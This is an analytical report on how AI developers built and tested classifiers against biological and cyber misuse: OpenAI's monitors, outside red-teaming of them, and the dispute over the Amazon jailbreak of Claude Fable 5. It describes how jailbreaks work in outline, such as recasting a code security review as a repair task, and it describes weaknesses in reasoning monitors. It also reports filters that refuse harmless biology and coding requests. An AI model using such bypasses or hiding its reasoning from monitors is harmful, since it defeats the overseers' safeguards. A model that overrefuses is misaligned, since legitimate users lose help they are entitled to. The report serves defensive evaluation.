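OpenAI used an early version of the monitor on o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models it released in April 2025. Its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, requires additional safeguards once a model reaches the "High" level, where it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI judged that both models fell just short of that level, so the framework did not yet require the monitor.

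OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes how the company tested the monitor. Red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological help and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor missed four of those conversations, a recall of 98.7%. With so few misses, the true recall for similar conversations could plausibly be between about 97% and 99.6%.

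OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation left out people who change their approach after a block. If each new attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once within about 53 attempts. A real attacker, who learns from each block, might need fewer. OpenAI relied on human monitoring to catch this kind of persistence, so even the first version of the monitor had to make repeated attempts visible to staff as well as block individual answers.

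### Two stages around ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses websites, runs code and reads files from services the user connects. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached the High level but treated it as if it had. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a two-stage monitor that ran on all of the agent's traffic and checked user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

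The policy behind the monitor sorts biological content into three classes. "Weaponization" covers help that has almost no legitimate use, such as evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. "High risk dual use" covers practical help with designing, modifying or growing self-replicating agents, which vaccine researchers may also need. "Low risk dual use" covers general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work. The reasoning model classifies each answer, and the system is meant to let through only the general explanations.

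Checking first whether a text concerns biology has an advantage over checking for jailbreaks, which is what the first stage of Anthropic's cascade does. The topic is fairly easy to identify, and it stays the same when someone invents a new jailbreak. The weakness is that a request disguised well enough to no longer look like biology would never reach the reasoning model.

OpenAI published results for each stage. Precision here means the share of flags that are right.

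| Stage | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Exchanges resembling ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and borderline cases, all labelled by biologists | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The system blocks an answer only if both stages flag it. If the stages make their mistakes independently, their combined recall is the product of the two figures:

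0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804, or about 80%

Whether the two models' misses are independent matters little to the combined recall. If the reasoning model would also have missed everything that the topic classifier missed, the combined recall would be 83.8%. If the two never missed the same exchange, it would be 0.960 + 0.838 − 1, or 79.8%. The combined recall therefore depends almost entirely on the reasoning model, and a perfect topic classifier would add at most four percentage points.

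The two recalls were measured on different material, so the 80% doesn't estimate the share of dangerous answers the monitor stops in practice. OpenAI set the first threshold to catch at least 95% of all biology, most of which is harmless, and an undisguised question about weaponising a virus should be easier to recognise than the average biology question. OpenAI built the second test from conversations that an earlier monitor had misclassified, so the drop from 98.7% on o3 to 83.8% is not evidence that the monitor got worse.

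As in Anthropic's cascade, a wrong flag at the first stage only triggers a second check, but a wrong flag from the reasoning model blocks a legitimate user. More than a third of the reasoning model's flags were wrong on the hard test, and OpenAI said it had accepted lower precision to get higher recall.

The monitor is also only the second line of defence, after the agent's own training. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the agent responded safely 87.9% of the time without the monitor. If the monitor stopped 80% of the unsafe responses, about 2.4% of these prompts would still produce one. The real figure is probably higher, since Karne found that classifiers do worse on requests a model answers than on those it refuses.

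### Who tested it before release

OpenAI first asked 16 experienced red-teamers, all with relevant doctorates, from its network of outside testers to attack a version of the product that already had early forms of the monitor. They tried to score as highly as possible on marking schemes based on real routes to a weapon. Of their 179 submissions, they considered 110 unsafe, and another 25 were complaints that the agent had refused harmless requests. Sixteen submissions scored above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and the company either fixed the cause or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

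FAR.AI, the research group behind the AI Security Leaderboard, tested the agent for 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, which let attacks past some layers of safeguards but not all, and judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, so a failure in that monitoring could remove much of the protection.

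SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had advised OpenAI on how an attacker might build a weapon. SecureBio's tests of the agent mainly measured capability. Eight of its staff used a helpful-only version, and the agent correctly answered four of ten hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Two virologists also spent about ten hours probing the agent's knowledge and what it would explain.

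In one campaign, OpenAI tested whether a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent would help beginners. People without a biology background answered questions about producing two biological agents, once with ordinary search engines and once with ChatGPT agent. With ChatGPT agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one biological agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, so the results make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

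OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the company had stress-tested its biology safeguards for more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. It lists these hours separately from the UK institute's work. The total is hard to interpret on its own because it doesn't measure how much the testers found.

### What the UK institute could see

The UK institute had already looked at an early version of o3's safeguards. In May 2025 a team of its attack specialists and biosecurity experts began a longer search for universal jailbreaks against the safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, the model OpenAI released that August. The American centre, CAISI, also received early access to prototypes, but OpenAI gave the British team an unusually detailed view of the system.

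| Access | What it let the institute do | What an outsider faces |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased prototypes of the safeguards | Find faults before the public could reach them | Only the released version |
| Helpful-only models | Attack the monitor without first defeating the model's refusals | Both defences at once |
| OpenAI's internal policy on biology | Know exactly where the limits lay | Guesswork, based on what gets blocked |
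| The monitor's written reasoning | See why an attempt failed and adjust the next one | At most, a notice that something was blocked |
| Selected safeguards and account bans switched off | Examine one part at a time and keep trying | A possible ban after repeated flags |

With this access, the institute could find attacks that an outsider would probably miss. A prompt that gets past the monitor when it is paired with a helpful-only model may still fail against the real product because the ordinary model refuses to answer. An outsider would usually need many blind attempts to get past both, and any of them might lead to a ban. The number of attacks the institute found is therefore a poor guide to the number a criminal would find.

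The same access lets testers find more faults per hour of work. Testers who can use only the public product spend most of their time on whichever defence stops them first, and learn little about the ones behind it. Switching off the first defence lets testers find weaknesses in the others before an attacker gets past it and can exploit them.

This should be only partly reassuring. Inside access makes an attack easier to discover, but if a universal jailbreak leaked, or someone else came up with the same idea, people with ordinary accounts might be able to copy it.

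### About one report a week

The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met roughly every week from May until GPT-5's release in August, and OpenAI built special configurations so the testers could follow up on particular results. The first rounds used o3 with an older set of safeguards. After four rounds, the institute had found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI reported in July that it had patched all seven.

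Over the whole period, the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, about one a week. Some led OpenAI's engineers to change the product, and others exposed mistakes in how its systems enforced the policy. Where a classifier had misjudged the content, OpenAI trained it further on the weakness. OpenAI also used a collection of the institute's universal jailbreaks, some found by hand and some by automated attacks, to improve the monitor and measure the improvement. This is a sensible way to keep old attacks from working again, but a better score on known attacks is weak evidence that the monitor will stop new ones.

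Some of the institute's most useful findings concerned product settings that let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation. An ordinary classifier test cannot reveal this problem, because the tester gives the text directly to the classifier. In the finished product, other software has to deliver the text, and if it fails to do so, even a classifier with perfect recall offers no protection. Finding such gaps requires testing the whole product, from the user's message to what appears on the screen.

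There are many such gaps to check in an agent, because it reads web pages and files, runs programs and displays its progress as it works. OpenAI described one remaining gap in July. Forbidden information could appear briefly in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in its visible steps, even if the monitor then blocked the final answer. The company thought such fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm. The bug Anthropic found during its first bounty was a similar fault in the surrounding software.

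### How much stronger the safeguards became

OpenAI reported that the institute thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, a universal attack on all the defences required sophisticated techniques, and the testers set off many flags while developing one. A malicious user who did the same would probably attract attention and eventually lose their account.

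There are good reasons to believe the system improved, because OpenAI repaired specific faults and the people who had found them, who had no product to sell, then attacked the repaired system. Universal attacks were harder to find by the end, but still possible. OpenAI published the account and chose what to include. It didn't report how long an attack took in May and in August, or how many flags each one set off, so readers can't tell whether attacks became twice as difficult or a hundred times as difficult. Anthropic's counts of vulnerabilities per query have their own problems, but they allow a rough calculation.

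The argument also depends heavily on account bans, which OpenAI tested by sending two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process. Every red-teamer active in that period ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, though the red-teamers were presumably not trying as hard as a real attacker would to spread suspicious requests over many accounts. A ban also may not keep an attacker out for long. The operator that Anthropic removed in May 2026 was back within days. Finally, the argument assumes that attackers develop their jailbreaks on OpenAI's service, where the company can see the failures, rather than perfecting them on another model first.

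On this evidence the safeguards did improve between May and August 2025, by an amount that nobody outside the two organisations can estimate.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology too, and activated the associated safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also describes a new training method called safe-completions. The model tries to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, rather than deciding whether to refuse based on the user's apparent intent. On a dual-use question, this may mean a general explanation without practical detail. This training suits a monitor that judges answers by how much practical help they contain. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely unchanged.

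By September 2026, OpenAI had changed the monitor's first stage. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it now combines an updated topic classifier with activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activations as Anthropic's and Google's probes do. If any classifier flags an exchange, the exchange goes to the second stage. This should raise recall but also send more exchanges to the reasoning model.

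For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has added activation classifiers that monitor the model while it writes. When they detect a pattern that often comes before harmful content, the system pauses the answer and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. An innocent user who sets off the classifiers faces only a short delay. Because activation patterns differ between models, OpenAI has to retrain and retune the classifiers for each one.

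OpenAI found that the reasoning model performed about as well as the one it had used with GPT-5.5. The main model's own resistance to jailbreaks changed more. On a fixed set of jailbreaks for the most severe biological requests, with no monitor running, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI's automated attackers designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. However, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra had not merely memorised the attacks.

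FAR.AI's warning about relying on the agent's reasoning has become more relevant. OpenAI measured how often its models obey instructions about what their written reasoning should look like. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 did so 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. OpenAI was mainly worried about models hiding their own misbehaviour, but a user might also be able to get a model that follows such instructions to reason about a dangerous task in innocent terms. Classifiers that read activations partly address this, since they do not depend on what the model writes.

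### Outside tests of the 2026 models

SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards with BioTIER, a set of harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. But Astra also refused more of the harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1% for Sol.

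SecureBio, not OpenAI, decided which requests belonged in the forbidden group, and it had noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that the answers a model does give can differ widely in risk. The 17.1% therefore should not be read as the share of weapons requests that succeed. The result does show how much test results depend on who decides which requests are forbidden. In OpenAI's own test of severe biology requests, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time without any monitor.

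Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards, using an interface from OpenAI that showed which stage had blocked an attempt. None of them found a serious jailbreak, defined as one that unlocks behaviour the policy forbids and leaves the model able to do the work well. OpenAI's internal red team, which could also see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them. Differences in access may partly explain the different results, as they did with the UK institute in 2025. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type.

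The UK AI Security Institute has continued to test OpenAI's models, though not always their safeguards. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it tested whether the two models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, could break into a realistic company network, and both did.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, the outside group SecureBio tested it with different safeguards switched on (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In one test, SecureBio asked for help evading the checks on DNA orders. With OpenAI's full safeguards on, every version of the model refused every request. With the biology classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all such requests under the same conditions. Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with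 the evasion. SecureBio pointed out that the same advice could work for a dangerous sequence.

The classifiers had hidden this fault. Someone testing the ordinary product would have seen a 100% refusal rate throughout, and could not have known that only one of the two layers was still working on this task. The missing layer matters because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, and because OpenAI can switch them off for vetted researchers.

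SecureBio received access on 26 October and reported the problem on 30 October. On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated versions, and with the classifiers off, the new model refused every request in the test. The fault may have been part of a wider decline in resistance to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), notes that OpenAI had seen such a decline and responded by adjusting the model's refusals for high-risk requests. The repair was fast, taking a week at most, but a perfect score on the test that exposed the fault is weaker evidence that the model would refuse other kinds of dangerous requests.

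## Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter: an outside finding, a suspension and a repair

SecureBio reported its finding about GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release, so OpenAI had time to fix the fault. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity filter on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for almost three weeks. Much of the argument before the model returned was about how serious the finding was, which the industry had no agreed way to measure.

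### One model sold as two products

Anthropic's Mythos-class models are exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and combining them into attacks. The company first offered one in April 2026 to 12 American technology and finance companies, under a program called Project Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan (2026) explain in *The week that changed AI* that the program was meant to let these companies repair their own software before attackers could find the same flaws.

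On 9 June Anthropic released a new Mythos-class model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable's filters stop it from answering certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, which go instead to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

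The filter therefore mattered more than the ones Anthropic launched in 2025, which were meant to block weapons help from a model that might not have been dangerous enough to need them. Fable's filter was meant to keep the public from using hacking skills that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on these safeguards. It also began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days, which closed a gap in its ability to investigate past misuse but was unpopular with customers.

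### Four kinds of cyber request

OpenAI's biology monitor first checks whether an exchange is about biology. A cybersecurity filter that blocked the whole topic would also block the people who protect software, so Anthropic has to distinguish between cybersecurity tasks. In July Anthropic published the policy that Fable's classifiers are meant to follow.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
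|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
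| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The prohibited tasks help attackers much more than defenders, although Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as evading detection. The high-risk tasks are everyday work for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. This work is a crime without the owner's permission, which a classifier can't reliably check. Anthropic plans to block these tasks until it can better restrict them to people it knows are legitimate.

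The line is hardest to draw for searches for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker in. Anthropic wants Fable to find those that other models can also find, because defenders gain more from fixing them than attackers gain from learning about them. It doesn't want Fable to find the very complex ones that usually only top experts can identify, or to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) automatically. A request to check a program for flaws can therefore belong in either dual-use category, depending on which flaws the program contains, which often nobody knows in advance. The line also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

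Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by blocking some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off in which false positives would frustrate users, but the public could use the model's other abilities.

The margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, that all the harmful ones score at least 60, and that a rewording lowers every score by 30 points. If the classifier blocks everything above 55, a harmful request that used to score 80 now scores 50 and gets through. If it blocks everything above 20, that request is still blocked, and the rewording lets through only requests that used to score between 20 and 50, all of them harmless. Real attacks are less uniform,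 since a rewording may hardly affect one request and completely disguise another.

Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it lets through only requests inside the margin or, in some cases, ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak is worse because it unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, though it is less serious than a universal jailbreak.

A filter with a wide margin blocks many harmless requests, and the more of these it blocks, the more ways there are to get past it without obtaining anything dangerous. Each such bypass still looks like a failure of the safeguards, and an outsider may have trouble telling it from the first sign of something worse.

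### Testing before the launch

Before the release, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak, and the company concluded that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. One outside tester sent Fable single-message requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading detection. Fable complied with none of them, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

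The British institute got further than these results suggest. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works through many steps. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak, made during a brief first round of testing.

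The institute may therefore have found no universal jailbreak at launch partly because it had so little time. Participants in a bounty had also failed to find one in more than 1,000 hours, while in April the same institute had found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six. Total testing hours are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who did the testing. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak for Fable eventually, and aimed to make the search take a lot of resources and to catch successful attacks quickly.

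### Amazon's report and the export controls

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and was one of the first Glasswing partners. Its researchers tested Fable in the days after the launch. In *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) cites a report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback, but it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests in response to that request.

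The researchers gave Fable code with known vulnerabilities. Fable refused to review the code for security but fixed it when they described the work as ordinary repair. The model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) bases this account on a blog post by Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request.

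Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss another matter. They encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that the hacking abilities of all the leading models were a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

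An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using either model without government approval.

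The order's text did not restrict American users, but it covered foreign residents and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone. The government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

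The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out, amid concern about which foreign organisations had access to Mythos. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, denied any connection with the earlier disputes.

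### How serious was it?

Sacks gave the administration's case in a post on X on 13 June. Nolan reports him as saying that a "trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government imposed the controls reluctantly. Anthropic had described the problem as minor, but Sacks wrote, "That is not what the trusted partner and the USG [US government] believe" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks thought any bypass that let people operate Mythos had to be serious, because Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

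Anthropic argued in its defence that weaker models could do the same things. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do that too.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. Moussouris, who also signed, thought the behaviour was exactly what defenders need from an AI model and shouldn't count as a bypass. Anthropic's choice of her as reviewer did not calm the dispute. Kahn reports that Axios quoted an official as saying the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

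The disagreement was partly about what to measure. Anthropic measured how much more an attacker would gain from the model than from another one, and on its evidence the answer was nothing. Sacks was concerned about the abilities the filter was meant to block. If the same trick could unlock Mythos's full abilities, it would matter little that the researchers had used it on easy problems.

Amazon's test could not settle that, because its code contained known and fairly simple vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find. The test showed that the filter had a hole, but not how much someone could do by exploiting it. A better test would use the same approach on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic said the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe such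 a test.

Anthropic has the stronger case about what the researchers obtained, because it named the models it had compared, while Sacks relied on the judgement of the partner and the government. The exploit code is the weakest point in Anthropic's argument. The company classed the whole finding as minor, although in its own policy it puts exploit development in the high-risk category and says it blocks automatic exploit writing. In Moussouris's account, which makes the episode sound milder still, the model wrote repairs and the researchers themselves turned its output into scripts for testing them.

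It is also less clear than Sacks suggested that Anthropic "refused" to fix the problem. In both accounts, the company argued against withdrawing the model, and an unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But Anthropic may have been unable to fix the problem immediately. The company often needs days to adjust a classifier, and it said officials had given it 90 minutes. Officials also reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

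### The repair and what it cost

By 16 June, talks in Washington had stalled. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access, along with a shared method for judging future jailbreaks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Moussouris had correctly predicted that any attempted fix would make the model worse for defenders, since the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris's other prediction, that nobody could meaningfully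 fix the problem, was too pessimistic, at least for this technique.

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the classifier would flag. This matters because coding is one of Claude's main uses, and even a small increase in the false-positive rate would interrupt a lot of work. Without that rate, the 99% figure shows only that the classifier does its narrow job. The figure also applies to the technique as Amazon reported it, which an attacker could change.

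The security benefit may also be small. When the classifier flags a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, the user may get much the same help. If Anthropic was right about the severity, the repair mostly inconvenienced programmers. It makes more sense as a precaution in case the same trick would have worked on harder problems.

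CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so by this account the department's own specialists thought well of the filter that had prompted it to impose the controls. Anthropic's summary is the only evidence of their view.

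FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* provided independent evidence on the repaired model on 29 July. FAR.AI tried to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It broke the safeguards on two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not those on the other two, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports Anthropic's claims about the safeguards as a whole, but it does not show how much the new classifier contributed, because the comparison did not include a June version of Fable.

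Anthropic also changed how it works with outsiders. It promised designated government partners earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with help from its staff during testing. It also said it would quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the repairs for independent testing. It created a team to monitor jailbreak reporting channels around the clock and opened a new reporting program through HackerOne. These changes should make officials less likely to first hear about a problem from another company's chief executive.

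### A scale for jailbreaks

Software companies have long used a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), to rate the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Nothing similar existed for jailbreaks in June, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic published a version in July called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which rates a jailbreak on four axes.

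| Axis | Question | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts | Widely available tools can do the same |
| Breadth | For how many different offensive tasks does it work? | Many targets and types of attack | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
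| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills, the first in hacking and the second in using language models, so a jailbreak that anyone can copy might still produce nothing useful to an expert hacker.

The scoring starts with capability gain. If that score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating, CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Otherwise, the scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is supposed to be several times more serious than the one before.

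Raters can raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if a repair would take a long time, or if the jailbreak became much worse in combination with others. The rule keeps a developer from calculating an embarrassing score and then arguing it down, but it does less to restrain a developer who gives low scores on the axes in the first place.

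Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in Log4j, logging software used in a huge number of programs. If someone had jailbroken a model and used it to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could detect the flaw, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a capability available nowhere else. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the same flaw today adds no capability, because every security scanner already detects it, so its level is zero.

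By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would score high on the last two axes, because the technique was easy to use and became public within days. But if weaker models could do everything it unlocked, the capability gain would be zero and the finding would be CJS-0. If the technique gave access to abilities unique to Mythos, the level could be high. The scale would not have ended the argument in June, but it would have narrowed it to whether the technique unlocked anything weaker models could not do, which testers could try to find out.

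Rating jailbreaks against existing tools also means that a rating can go out of date in weeks, because a competitor's new model can turn a serious jailbreak into an informational one. A jailbreak's score might also fall if attackers can easily get dangerous help from a competitor's poorly protected model, since jailbreaking a well-protected one would then add little. The lower score may be a fair estimate of the additional risk, but it would let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else.

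A jailbreak technique's discoverability score stays at zero if the trusted person who reports it keeps it secret, but a news story explaining the technique can raise the score overnight. Developers and governments therefore have a reason to keep the details of a jailbreak that still works confidential while they argue about it, even though this makes their claims harder for others to check.

### Who should do the scoring

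Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) welcomes the proposal but warns against repeating the history of CVSS. For years US government agencies used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, although the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The government has since replaced that approach with one that considers more context. The jailbreak scale has a similar gap, because none of its four axes covers what the model can access. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

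The newsletter's author also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer to see it run by an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of the most serious software risks. OWASP already has a project for scoring AI vulnerabilities, whose founding members include the author and people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Those companies would therefore have less control over the scale if it moved there, but would still have some influence.

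CNAS would give the job to the government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on models from across the industry and rate the risk. The proposal's four axes differ slightly from Anthropic's. One is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for long tasks that the model carries out by itself, which Anthropic's scale does not measure separately. Like Anthropic, CNAS gives a low rating to a jailbreak that unlocks only abilities available elsewhere, so both scales require the same evidence on the main point of dispute in June.

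Every party to the June dispute had a stake in its outcome. Anthropic wanted to keep its product on sale. Amazon had found the problem, but it also had billions invested in Anthropic and later helped draft the scale. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. Outside testers have also complained about how developers handle their reports. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, from experience at FAR.AI, that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone how quickly to act.

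Separating the measurement from the decision would make sense. Capability gain is the most important factor and the one a developer has the strongest reason to underrate, so an outside body should measure it by running the same tasks on the jailbroken model and its competitors. CAISI has the access and staff to do this, and its reported verdict on Fable suggests that its specialists can disagree with the officials above them. Publishing at least a summary of the comparison would let others judge whether politics had influenced it. The developer could still design the repair, since it knows the system best.

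For now, the industry is doing much of the work itself. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks similar to CVSS. A rating does not determine the response. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and CNAS lists government responses ranging from a patch to cutting off public access. Neither specifies how severe a jailbreak must be before the government may take a model off the market.

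## Claude Fable 5's biology filter: too many false positives, and how they were reduced

Users complained that Fable 5's biology filter caught too many harmless questions, whereas the dispute over its cybersecurity filter began with requests that got past it. When Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June 2026, the biology filter caught almost every question about biology, including ones a schoolchild might ask. Anthropic cut these false positives in several steps over the next five months. It reported how far the blocking fell, but not how many dangerous requests the narrower filter still caught.

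### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Earlier Claude models had classifiers that blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. At the launch, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough. It had designed the older filters mainly to stop novices, but it was now worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research. The models had also become better at practical scientific work.

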